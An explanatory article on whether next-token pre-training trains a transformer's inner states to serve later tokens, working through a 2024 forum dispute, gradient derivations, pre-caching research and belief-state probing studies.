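# Do later tokens shape the inner layers of a transformer? Next-token training and the "tail wags the dog" dispute

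## The dispute and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Nearly all large ones today are transformers, neural networks that represent each piece of the text as a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of steps called layers. Developers first train such a network only to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. Researchers disagree about whether this training leads the network to compute numbers that help predict only the next piece or also pieces much further on.

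Suppose a story introduces the doctor on duty, Marta, in its second sentence, and the word after her name is "yawned". Ten sentences later a patient collapses, a nurse shouts for the doctor, and the story names Marta again. Knowing Marta's profession helps little in predicting "yawned" but helps a lot in predicting her name after the nurse's shout. A trained transformer may well record her profession in the numbers it computes for the first "Marta". It may have learned to do this from errors in predicting the very next word, as with "yawned", or from errors in predicting words many sentences later, in training texts where such a record would have helped.

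That is a question about training history, separate from whether the numbers at "Marta" can be used to predict the later words. The model could have learned to record her profession there entirely because of errors in predicting later words, even if that record doesn't predict any particular sentence. The numbers might also support a decent guess at later words only because whatever helps predict the next word tends to help predict those too.

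### Tokens, positions and the next-token loss

Transformers work on tokens, short stretches of text. The essay *next token prediction is a misleading term*, which objects to dismissing language models as next-token predictors, describes a token as about the length of a word. It points out that "next-token prediction" refers to the first step of training, known as base training or pre-training. Companies usually train a model further, using other signals, before releasing it as a chatbot.

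Every token has a position in the sequence. The teaching post *information flow in transformers* uses the example input "Fido", "is", "a", "dog". Along with the words, the network needs each word's position number, because otherwise it would have no information about their order. The computation at position i produces a probability for every token that could come at position i+1. At position 3, with "Fido is a" as its input, a good model gives "dog" a high probability.

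Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

p(tokens 1 to n) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, credit this factorisation with making left-to-right generation efficient. However, such a model cannot tractably compute the probability of a passage given the text on both sides of it. In the story about Marta, the one-way order means that the numbers the network computes at her first mention can draw only on the words up to and including her name. The nurse's shout can influence those numbers only through what the network learned from other texts, or from the same text on an earlier pass.

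The penalty for a prediction is the next-token loss. At position i it is

ℓ_i = −log p(token i+1 | tokens 1 to i)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 when the model gives the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred. Training minimises the sum of the losses over the positions of a text, L = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_(n−1), averaged over a very large number of texts.

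During this training, the network always receives the true earlier tokens, whatever it predicted. This is called teacher forcing. If the model assigns a high probability to "cat" after "Fido is a", position 4 still receives "dog". A prediction therefore does not change the text the network must predict next, and pre-training does not directly reward outputs that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. However, teacher forcing does not settle whether the numbers inside the network at one position can improve later predictions.

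The loss changes the network through gradients. A transformer contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (gradient of L for that weight)

A procedure called the backward pass computes the gradients, starting at the losses and working backwards through the layers. It also computes a gradient for each of the intermediate lists of numbers. Training does not store or adjust those lists, because the network computes them afresh for every text. Saying that a loss "trains" the numbers at some position is shorthand for saying that its gradient passes through those numbers to the weights that produced them.

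### Layers, attention and the causal mask

A hidden state, or representation, is the list of numbers that a transformer holds at one position after one layer. Each layer computes a correction to the state it receives and adds it to that state. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that add to this stream. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the sequence, and a feed-forward network processes the state at each position separately.

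Attention works with three vectors per position, each of which comes from multiplying the hidden state h by a matrix of weights:

query q_i = W_Q h_i, key k_i = W_K h_i, value v_i = W_V h_i

The query at position i represents the kind of information that would be useful there. Each key describes what its position offers, and each value holds the content that attention passes on. For each available position j, the layer computes a score, the dot product q_i · k_j divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, and then averages the values using those weights. Another matrix turns this average into the correction added to the residual stream at position i.

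If the scores at the position of "a" in "Fido is a" are 2 for "Fido" and 0 for both "is" and "a", the shares are about 0.79 for "Fido" and 0.11 for each of the others. Most of what attention adds at that position therefore comes from the state at "Fido". In the story, the same operation after the nurse's shout can copy information about a profession from the state at the first "Marta", if that state contains it.

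The causal mask restricts the average to positions up to and including i. Without it the task would be trivial, because teacher forcing puts the true token i+1 in the input and position i could copy it. The mask also matters for the dispute because it stops information from flowing right to left, so the hidden states at "Fido" are the same whether the text ends there or continues for a thousand words. The network can therefore compute all of a text's next-token predictions in one pass, reusing each earlier state for every later position.

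*Information flow in transformers* warns against analogies with tidy programming, in which a function takes only the inputs it needs. Picturing the computation at position i as a self-contained module for predicting token i+1 is one such analogy. According to the post, the restrictions in a transformer do not resemble what a human programmer would normally write, and the reasons for them have little to do with modularity.

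A state at one position can affect predictions at later positions only if another attention layer follows. In a twelve-layer network, the state at "Marta" after layer 11 supplies keys and values to the attention in layer 12, both at that position and at every later one. No attention follows layer 12, so its output at "Marta" is used only to compute the probabilities for the next token, "yawned". The state after any earlier layer can therefore help predict the next token, tokens beyond it, or both. Each layer uses the same weight matrices at every position.

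### The exchange of March 2024

The phrase "tail wags the dog" entered this subject in an exchange of comments on the forum LessWrong on 13 and 14 March 2024. The exchange began with an informal experiment in which a user told several chatbots that he was thinking of either 0 or 1 and asked them to guess. In one version of the prompt, he asked the chatbot to reply "1" if it guessed one and "zero" if it guessed zero. The second version replaced "zero" with a string of random letters. GPT-4 gave the two answers about equally often in the first version and never produced the random string in the second. Gemini Advanced behaved similarly, but Claude 3 produced a random string every time. The user wondered whether a model might have something like a preference for predictable text, even though, as he put it, people generally accept that language models do not really "care about" predicting the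 next token.

The experiment used about ten attempts per prompt, and the chatbots contradicted each other, so it could not settle much. The argument that followed was about the premise.

One commenter, defending the next-token description, rejected this view. He wrote that developers train a language model to predict the next token, and that this is the only thing the model cares about. He did not claim that models are myopic, meaning blind to everything past the next token, since they imitate human writers, whose plans leave traces in later text. But he argued that where a model appears to care about later tokens, it does so "solely as a way to improve the next-token prediction".

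He confined this to models that had only been pre-trained. Chatbots such as GPT-4 have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights using a score for the whole response, and he agreed that these models do take later tokens into account. As evidence, he compared how the two kinds of model responded when asked for a poem that does not rhyme. An early model without such training, davinci-001, would typically write one and then continue with a blog post or comments, as web pages do. A chatbot would begin correctly but go back to rhyming. He reported this from experience, without counts, and added that the contrast was fading because newer training data contain so much chatbot output.

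A critic replied that the defender had misunderstood the backward pass. According to the critic, only a very small part of the model trains exclusively on the next token, and most of it trains on what the critic called "conditioned future informativity". The critic did not define the term, but in context it means roughly that a hidden state, given the text so far, should carry whatever is informative about the text still to come.

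The defender asked, informative for what? His own answer was the next token, or equivalently the last one. This answer assumes a particular way of counting training examples, in which "Fido is a dog" contains three: "Fido" with the answer "is", "Fido is" with the answer "a", and "Fido is a" with the answer "dog". Each example has one answer, at its end, and its loss measures only the prediction of that answer. Engineers run all three in one pass, which the defender considers a way to save computation without changing the objective. He then invited the critic to explain "how the tail wags the dog" in such a network.

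"The tail wags the dog" means that a minor part controls the whole. Here the dog is the next-token objective, and the tail is the usefulness of inner states for later tokens. The defender used the phrase to argue that the critic had mistaken a by-product of the objective for the objective itself.

The critic replied by asking which token's output training optimises for at token i in a non-final layer, and whether it is i+1. The critic argued that the architecture itself does not favour any particular later token within the context window, the stretch of text that the network can process at once. It has to be general about both what information it gathers and where that information goes. The critic allowed one exception, for details that later tokens will supply more easily. For instance, if the story calls Marta "the doctor" again just before the nurse's shout, there is less reason to store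 her profession from the start.

The critic attributed the states' lean towards the next token to a competitive advantage of position. The state at "Marta" is better placed to predict "yawned" than any earlier state because it has access to more recent words. Later positions already have "yawned" in their input, so they don't have to predict it. The position just before a token therefore tends to be the one that predicts it. But some tokens are more informative about a distant part of the text than about the next token, and the critic's example was a name that the text may mention again. For such tokens, the critic expected training mainly to prepare the state for later use, at no fixed distance. The critic based this argument on the architecture and cited no measurements.

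The defender replied that he had already covered this point. He agreed that a non-final layer can optimise for arbitrary tokens within the window, and that this may even be the dominant effect at a given position, but said it does so only insofar as this helps the final layer predict the final token. He wrote that "the dog wags the tail" because all the gradients come from that prediction.

By this stage, both the defender and the critic accepted that inner layers can help predict tokens well beyond the next one, and neither suggested that pre-training contains any loss other than next-token losses. They still disagreed about which of these facts should decide what the model is "trained on". The defender thought it depended on where the gradient comes from, while the critic thought it depended on what a state is used for.

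The critic answered, "There is no 'the final token' for weights not at the final layer". Each example the defender counted has one last token to predict, but the weights of an inner layer produce states that feed many predictions in the same text, and training does not adjust them for any one of those predictions alone. The critic added that a sum need not be the same kind of thing as its parts. Training shapes a language model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), so calling the model an "activation optimizer" would be strictly true, but it would be a strange basis for ascribing motives to the finished network. The critic suggested that by "next-token prediction" the defender may have meant only that the model represents the distribution of its training text and does not pursue some score on its output. If so, the critic thought this was an unclear way to say it.

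## How errors on later tokens reach earlier positions

The chain rule settles part of the dispute over how a sum of next-token losses affects an inner layer, because it gives a separate gradient for each pair of loss and position.

### One gradient for each pair of positions

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which hides where a gradient comes from. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, get round this by supposing for a moment that each position has its own copy of the weights. Let θ_i be the copy at position i. Because of the causal mask, the prediction at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i and on the copies θ_1 to θ_i. The total loss on a text is then

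L = ℓ_1(θ_1) + ℓ_2(θ_1, θ_2) + ℓ_3(θ_1, θ_2, θ_3) + …

The copy θ_1 appears in every term because every later position can use what the network computed at position 1. The copy at the last position appears only in the last term.

In a real transformer, all the copies equal a single set of weights θ. When one quantity enters a formula in several places, its derivative is the sum of the derivatives for the separate places. For example, the derivative of a × b is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. If a and b both equal θ, these add up to 2θ, which is the derivative of θ². For the loss, the same rule gives

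∇L = sum of ∇θ_i ℓ_j over all positions i and all j ≥ i

Here ∇θ_i ℓ_j is the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights as the network uses them at position i. Pairs with j < i contribute nothing, because the computation at one position cannot affect an earlier prediction. "Fido is a dog" contains three predictions, and six of the nine pairs carry a gradient:

| Weights as used at | Loss on "is" | Loss on "a" | Loss on "dog" |
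|---|---|---|---|
| position 1, "Fido" | own | later | later |
| position 2, "is" | none | own | later |
| position 3, "a" | none | none | own |

The entries marked "later" are the later-token gradients. Wu and colleagues call them off-diagonal, after their place in this table, and describe them as the training signals that encourage a model to prepare for tokens beyond the next one. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) divide the same sum into "prediction" (j = i) and "state" (j > i). Both parts pass through the same hidden state, and they argue that the two jobs compete for it.

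A text with 1,024 predictions has 1,024 pairs of a position and its own loss, and 523,776 pairs of a position and a later loss. Gradients from later tokens are therefore far more numerous, but their combined effect is not necessarily larger, since many of them may be close to zero.

### The path from a later loss to an earlier state

In the story about Marta, let i be the position of her first mention and j the position just before her name appears again, after the nurse's shout. If the model gives "Marta" a low probability at j, the loss ℓ_j is large. The backward pass goes from that loss down through the layers at position j. At each attention layer, part of the gradient passes to earlier positions.

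Let a_ji be the share of attention that position j gives to position i. The attention layer computes an average of the values, o_j = sum of a_ji v_i over all i ≤ j. Let δ_j be the gradient of ℓ_j with respect to o_j, which describes how the loss would respond to small changes in what attention delivered. The gradient then reaches position i through its value and through its key:

gradient on the value: ∂ℓ_j/∂v_i = a_ji δ_j

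gradient on the key: ∂ℓ_j/∂k_i = a_ji [δ_j · (v_i − o_j)] q_j / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The value formula concerns the content that position i supplies. If position j gave "Marta" 0.79 of its attention, the value there receives 0.79 of the correction. The key formula concerns how easily position j finds that content. The bracket compares the value at i with the average that position j actually received. If more of the value at i would have lowered the loss, the training step moves the key towards the query, and similar positions will attract more attention in future.

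Both gradients then pass through weight matrices into the hidden state, and from there into the weights that produced it:

∂ℓ_j/∂h_i = W_Vᵀ (gradient on the value) + W_Kᵀ (gradient on the key)

∇θ_i ℓ_j = (∂h_i/∂θ_i)ᵀ ∂ℓ_j/∂h_i

The superscript T denotes the transpose of a matrix, which the chain rule uses to pass gradients back through a matrix multiplication. These formulas cover one attention head. A real layer runs several heads in parallel and rescales the state beforehand, which adds terms to the formulas but doesn't change the path by which errors reach earlier positions.

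Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, derives the whole backward pass by hand. The forward pass multiplies the values by a table of attention shares. Because of the causal mask, the row for each position has entries only for itself and earlier positions. The backward pass multiplies the errors by the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so each position collects errors only from itself and later positions.

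Both routes contain the factor a_ji, so when a_ji is near zero, the state at position i gets almost no gradient from ℓ_j through that attention operation. At the start of training, when the attention scores are close to one another, each earlier state gets a small part of the gradient. As training concentrates attention on the useful states, the gradient concentrates on them too. Learning to store information and learning to retrieve it can therefore reinforce each other.

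The path may also have several steps. The position of "doctor" in the nurse's shout might collect information from the first "Marta" in one layer, and position j might collect it from "doctor" in a higher layer. The gradient returns through both steps. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over all such chains of positions. A chain can have no more steps between positions than there are attention layers above the starting state.

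The same mechanism operates after pre-training. *AlphaToken* (2026) presents a method for valuing individual tokens at this stage. The method adds each token's own gradient to the gradients that flow back through its hidden state from later losses. The formula includes only the gradients that pass through the attention values, which the paper treats as the dominant route. The argument covers supervised fine-tuning, which trains on sample responses, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

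One route is missing altogether: because of teacher forcing, no gradient runs from a later loss back through an earlier prediction.

### Running each prefix separately

The derivation supports the defender's view that processing the three examples in "Fido is a dog" together only saves computation. Suppose an engineer runs "Fido", "Fido is" and "Fido is a" separately and scores only the last prediction of each. Because of the causal mask, the network computes the same states for "Fido is" whether or not "a" follows. The three losses are therefore exactly ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_3, and adding their gradients gives

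∇ℓ_1 + ℓ_2's gradient + ℓ_3's gradient = ∇(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3) = ∇L

The sum of the three gradients equals the gradient from a single pass. This requires that the weights stay fixed until all three gradients have been added, and that both procedures use the same position numbers and randomly switch off the same units during training. For 1,024 prefixes, separate runs process 524,800 positions in total, while the joint run processes 1,024.

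But running the prefixes separately does not remove the later-token gradients. The example "Fido is a" has one answer, "dog", and the error on that answer trains the weights through their use at all three positions. Each separate run supplies one column of the table above. The row for "Fido" shows which losses train the state there, and it contains all three. That state appears in three of the examples, and the answer is "is" in only one of them.

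The columns and the rows contain the same six gradients. The defender was right that packing the examples together leaves the objective unchanged, and the critic was right that an inner state at position i has no single target.

The state at the first "Marta" still cannot depend on the later words of the story, because of the causal mask. Those words act only through the losses, which change the weights and therefore the states the network computes for similar openings in future.

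For the same reason, training cannot tailor a state to a particular continuation. Stories that begin with a doctor called Marta may go on to an emergency, a drive home or a conversation about her sister. The gradient on the state, averaged over the texts that share an opening, is

average of (∂ℓ_i/∂h_i + ∂ℓ_(i+1)/∂h_i + … + ∂ℓ_(n−1)/∂h_i), given tokens 1 to i

A record of Marta's profession can help the model predict many of the possible continuations, but the model cannot record her sister's name before the text gives it. The more the possible continuations differ, the more training favours information that is useful across many of them.

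### The last layer and the weights behind one prediction

The critic claimed that only a very small part of the model trains exclusively on the next token. One can check this by looking for the weights whose use at position i affects only the loss ℓ_i.

They are in the last layer, whose output no later position can read. In GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the query at "Marta" in layer 12 affects only what information "Marta" collects. The output matrix and the feed-forward network then process that information to predict "yawned". In a lower layer, these components change a state that later positions can read, so losses at later positions train them too.

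Each state in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and the feed-forward network expands it to 3,072 before reducing it again. The weights in question are therefore

query matrix: 768 × 768 = 589,824

output matrix: 768 × 768 = 589,824

feed-forward matrices: 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592

These come to 5,898,240. *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2* gives 124,439,808 for the whole model, so at each position about 4.7% of the weights learn only from the error in that position's own prediction. Smaller groups of parameters, such as the constants that these components add, contribute fewer than 10,000 more.

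How to count the last layer's key and value matrices is a matter of convention. At "Marta", they turn the state into keys and values that later positions read, so later losses reach them. Wu and colleagues instead assign the matrices to the position that reads their output, so each use counts toward that position's own loss. Under their convention, the count rises to about 7.1 million, or 5.7%.

The token embedding matrix makes a larger difference. It holds 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, 38.6 million in all, or 31% of the model. GPT-2 uses the same matrix at both ends of the network, as the interactive calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* shows. At the input, the matrix supplies the first state at "Marta", which later positions can draw on. At the output, it converts the final state into scores for the possible next tokens, and in this role it receives gradient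 only from that position's own loss. The matrix therefore trains on both kinds of signal. If GPT-2 had a separate output matrix of the same size, the weights with a single target would make up 44.5 million of 163 million, or 27%, which is hard to call a very small part.

With a shared matrix, the critic's claim becomes stronger as models get deeper, because they still have only one last layer. The largest standard transformer that Monea and colleagues trained has 48 layers and 1.678 billion parameters. By the same method, about 28 million of those parameters, or 1.7%, serve only one prediction at a time.

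These figures show how many weights later losses can reach, but not how strong the signal is, and the critic offered no evidence on its strength. Wu and colleagues measured it in Pythia-410M, whose developers published copies of its weights from throughout training. At each stage, they split the gradient into a part from each position's own loss and a part from later losses. The part from each position's own loss was consistently larger, and they concluded that immediate next-token prediction dominates training.

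That result is evidence against the critic's view that the model is trained mostly for later use, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The convention used for keys and values counts some of the signal from later losses as part of the own-loss gradient. Comparing total gradient sizes also doesn't show what happens to a particular feature, meaning a direction in the hidden state whose value tracks some property of the text. The own-loss gradient may be large in total but zero for the feature that records Marta's profession, in which case a small gradient from later losses would determine whether the model learns it.

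Monea and colleagues measured how the gradient signal from later losses varies with distance, up to 512 tokens. For a position i, they divided the size of the gradient from the loss k tokens later by the size of the gradient from the position's own loss. They left out the output matrix because it serves only the current prediction. They compared a standard transformer with a variant that gives every token two slots, one to store information for later positions and one to predict the next token. At every distance, the ratio was higher in the storage slots than in the standard model, and lower in the prediction slots. This fits the derivation, since later positions can read the storage slots for the rest of the text but the prediction slots only within a short window. The storage slots' higher ratio may also come partly from a smaller denominator, since a storage slot makes no prediction itself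 and may get less gradient from its position's own loss.

### Breadcrumbs, and three routes to a feature

Suppose the state at the first "Marta" records her profession, and a later position uses that record. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes the record for later use, even if it doesn't help predict "yawned". Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help predict the next token are also the ones that most help later. For example, doctors on duty might yawn more often than other characters, so the record would help predict "yawned", and later positions would benefit from it without any separate preparation.

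Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that these two explanations leave something out. They asked how a transformer comes to compute a feature at a position where an optimal prediction of the next token does not require it. Their answer divides the gradient into three parts, relative to one chosen hidden state:

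- Direct learning is the part that runs from the loss on token i+1 through the state at i. If recording Marta's profession improves the prediction of "yawned", this part favours the record.
- Pre-caching is the part that runs from losses at later positions through the state at i. The loss on her name after the nurse's shout contributes here.
- Circuit sharing is the effect of everything that reaches the weights without passing through that state. In another sentence, the profession of a person may matter for the very next word, as in "the surgeon, Ana, operated". The weights that learn to record it there are the same weights that process "Marta".

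To separate these parts exactly, Rofin and colleagues use an operation called a stop-gradient. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but makes the backward pass treat the chosen state as a fixed number, so no gradient can pass through it. Write ∇ℓ_j for the ordinary gradient of the loss at position j, and ∇ℓ_j^sg for the gradient with the state at position i, layer k, held fixed in this way. Then

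direct = ∇ℓ_i − ∇ℓ_i^sg

pre-cached = sum of (∇ℓ_j − ∇ℓ_j^sg) over all j > i

shared = sum of ∇ℓ_j^sg over all j

Subtracting the stopped gradient from the ordinary one leaves only the gradient that passed through the chosen state. Losses before position i drop out of the pre-cached part because that state cannot affect them. Adding the three lines cancels every stopped gradient and gives ∇L. Rofin and colleagues prove this identity for any layer and any position, without approximation or assumptions about what the model has learned.

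The direct and pre-cached parts have the same last stretch to travel, from the chosen state into the weights behind it:

direct = Jᵀ ∂ℓ_i/∂h_i

pre-cached = Jᵀ (sum of ∂ℓ_j/∂h_i over all j > i)

where J gives the rate at which each entry of the state changes with each weight. The two parts can therefore oppose each other. If recording Marta's profession takes up room in the state and makes "yawned" slightly harder to predict, the direct part pushes against the record while the pre-cached part pushes for it. Training follows the total.

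The division does not match the table of positions above exactly, because it depends on which state one chooses. Suppose one chooses the state at "Marta" after layer 6. A gradient from the loss on "yawned" can flow through that state and then back, through attention, to the earlier word "doctor". This is a later-token gradient for the position of "doctor", but part of direct learning for the chosen state. A later position may also read the state at "Marta" in layer 3. The resulting gradient is a later-token gradient for the position of "Marta", but it bypasses the layer-6 state and so falls into the shared part, which therefore contains somewhat more than its name suggests.

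### An example with a single weight

A model with two positions and one weight is enough to see all three parts. It computes a state at each position by multiplying the input by the same weight w:

h1 = w·x1, h2 = w·x2

prediction 1 = 0·h1, prediction 2 = h1 + h2

The first prediction does not depend on h1, and the second depends on both states, much as it would with attention. In this example, both inputs are 1, w is 0.5, and the correct answers are 0 and 2. The loss is half the squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, to keep the arithmetic simple.

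Both states are then 0.5. Prediction 1 is 0, which is correct, so its loss is 0. Prediction 2 is 1, so its error is 1 − 2 = −1 and its loss is 0.5. The gradient of that loss with respect to each state is −1, and each state changes at a rate of 1 as w changes. Relative to h1, the gradient on w is made up as follows:

- direct, from loss 1 through h1: 0
- pre-cached, from loss 2 through h1: −1
- shared, from loss 2 through h2: −1

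The total gradient is −2. A training step subtracts the gradient, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both states rise with it, prediction 2 goes from 1 to 1.4, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The change in h1 does not improve the first prediction. The defender is still right that every error in the example is a position's error on its own target.

The same −2 splits differently relative to h2. The gradient from loss 2 through h2 counts as direct, the gradient through h1 as shared, and the pre-cached part is 0 because no third position uses h2.

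To block pre-caching, hold h1 fixed in the backward pass when the second prediction uses it. To block sharing, give each position its own weight, both starting at 0.5. The results are:

| Routes open to h1 | Gradient on its weight | h1 after one step | h1 after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | −2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| direct and shared | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| direct and pre-cached | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
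| direct only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When pre-caching is blocked, h1 still reaches 1, but more slowly. The second position needs a larger h2, and raising the shared weight also raises h1. When sharing is blocked, the second loss raises h1 through the first position's own weight. h1 stays at its starting value only when both routes are blocked. Even then, the second prediction eventually becomes correct, because the second position's weight can grow to 1.5 to compensate. A low final loss therefore doesn't show which route produced h1 in this example.

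Now let x2 be 0, so that h2 is always 0 and the second prediction depends on h1 alone. The second prediction is now 0.5, its error is −1.5, and its loss is 1.125. The pre-cached gradient is −1.5, while the direct and shared gradients are both 0, so only the pre-cached gradient can change the weight. When pre-caching is allowed, the weight grows to 2 and the loss falls to 0. When it is blocked, the weight never changes and the loss stays at 1.125.

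Researchers block the same routes in full-sized networks. In the myopic training that Wu and colleagues introduced, later positions use the earlier states as usual, but the backward pass treats those states as fixed. All positions still share weights, as in the second row of the table, so a myopic model can still compute a feature at a position where it has no immediate use if the feature helps predict the next token at another position.

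To limit sharing, Rofin and colleagues use one set of weights for the positions before a chosen point m and another for the rest. Later positions can still read the keys and values of earlier ones, so pre-caching across m continues. Positions on the same side of m also still share weights. When they combine this with myopic training, nothing after m can influence the weights that process the text before it.

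Rofin and colleagues argue that sharing carries a feature from positions where it helps predict the next token to positions where it doesn't, while pre-caching can build a feature that doesn't help predict the next token at any position. They say pre-caching therefore allows a transformer to learn procedures that need more than one attention layer.

One example is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated phrases. Suppose a text contains "Marta yawned" and later "Marta" again. In one layer, the state at "yawned" records that the preceding token was "Marta". In a higher layer, the second "Marta" attends to the state with that record, which raises the probability of "yawned" as the next token. For this prediction, the record helps only when the name returns, possibly hundreds of tokens later, and the loss at that point can train it through pre-caching. In ordinary text, though,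 knowing the preceding token often helps predict the next one too, so direct learning could produce the same record, consistent with the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

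## When predicting well requires keeping information for later

A mathematical argument older than transformers implies that predicting the next token as well as possible at every position requires keeping some records, like the induction head's, that don't help predict the token immediately ahead but are useful much later. The argument holds strictly for networks that carry a single running state, but is considerably weaker for transformers.

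### The loss on a whole text

Taking the negative logarithm of a text's probability turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum of next-token losses:

L = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_(n−1) = −log p(tokens 2 to n | token 1)

If developers place a marker before the text, the model also predicts token 1, and the total becomes −log p(tokens 1 to n). Minimising the summed loss is therefore the same as maximising the probability the model gives to the whole text. Averaged over the texts that some source produces, the sum has two parts:

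average L = H + D

H is the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for whole texts differ from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match.

Suppose a source produces only two texts, "A x A" and "B x B", equally often. At position 1 the next token is always x, so even a model that confuses A with B can have zero loss there. At position 2, a model that still has access to the first letter can predict the third token with certainty, again with zero loss. A model without that access can do no better than give each letter a probability of one half, for a loss of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Minimizing the total loss therefore requires keeping A and B apart, even though the prediction at position 1 does not.

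### Belief states

The same reasoning applies to any source with a hidden condition that affects what comes next. Such a source is usually modeled as a hidden Markov model, a machine with a set of hidden states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

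Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, took this idea from computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x the new belief state is

η′ = η T^(x) / (sum of the entries of η T^(x))

The entry in row s and column s′ of the table T^(x) is the probability that the machine, starting in state s, emits x and moves to s′. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

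One of their examples is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle: S0 before the 0, S1 before the 1, and SR before the random bit. The observer does not know where in the cycle the text begins. Applying the update rule gives:

| Tokens so far | Belief in S0, S1, SR | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
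|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three histories lead to the same prediction for the next token. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 0 if the history was "0 1" and 1 if it was "1 0". A predictor that has merged these two histories can't get both cases right.

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward only one vector, which it computes from the previous vector and the new token. If two histories produce the same vector, the network will make the same predictions for both whenever the same tokens follow. Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that an optimal recurrent network must keep in that vector everything about the past that helps predict any part of the future. They call the implication for transformers "much less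 obvious". They hypothesized that an optimal transformer holds the same information at each position, spread across the layers of its residual stream.

### Belief states in small transformers

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sources whose belief states they could calculate. Each network had four layers, 64 entries in the residual stream and a context window of ten tokens. Its only training was next-token prediction. They then fitted a linear regression

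b ≈ W a + c

where a is the network's state on some input, b is the true belief state for that input, and W and c are fitted by least squares. If the fit is good, the network's state contains the belief state in a form that needs only a weighted sum to read.

Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered the fractal from the state after the last layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared for inputs held back from the regression, but collapsed to a point when they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs.

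These checks show that the fractal is not an accident of the fitting procedure, but Mess3 cannot show that a transformer keeps information for later. From the transition probabilities in the paper, the chance that the next token is A works out at

0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the first hidden state)

and the same formula links B and C to the other two states. Anyone who knows the next-token probabilities can therefore calculate the belief state, so a network that represented only the next token would produce the same fractal. The location of the fit is no help either, because no later position can read the output of the last layer.

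The second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the first bit has the same role as A or B. It doesn't help predict the second bit, which is random, but it is needed to predict the third. RRXOR has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution.

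Here Shai and colleagues found the belief states by joining the activations from all the layers at a position into one long vector. They did not find them in any single layer, including the last. The distances between the network's representations of different belief states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token distributions (R² = 0.31).

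Of the two experiments, only this one bears on the dispute. At a given position, the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. These were no longer easy to read by the last layer, where only that prediction remained to be made. However, the joined vector gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. A linear record is also not the only solution, since Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with weights chosen by hand by a hackathon participant that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

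The original forum post, also titled *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, presented Mess3 but left out RRXOR. In a review of the post about 600 days later, Shai said he would change that, because RRXOR tests more directly for information beyond the next token. He added that a team at Simplex, the research organisation he co-founded, was working on a more precise test of the difference between representing the next token and representing the far future.

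### Larger models and more complicated sources

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same structure in six openly available language models with about two to nine billion parameters. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, without updating any weights, so each model had to infer the source from the sequence itself. Thirty of the sources were new designs, in which belief states carry more information than next-token probabilities.

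Linear probes, small models trained to read a property out of hidden states, recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. Where the belief state contained more than the next-token probabilities, the probes recovered more than those probabilities could explain. For Mess3, they did not, as the algebra predicts. Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the hidden state that the probes had identified. Predictions became much worse when they inserted an unrelated belief state but stayed about as good when they kept the right one, so the models use this information to predict.

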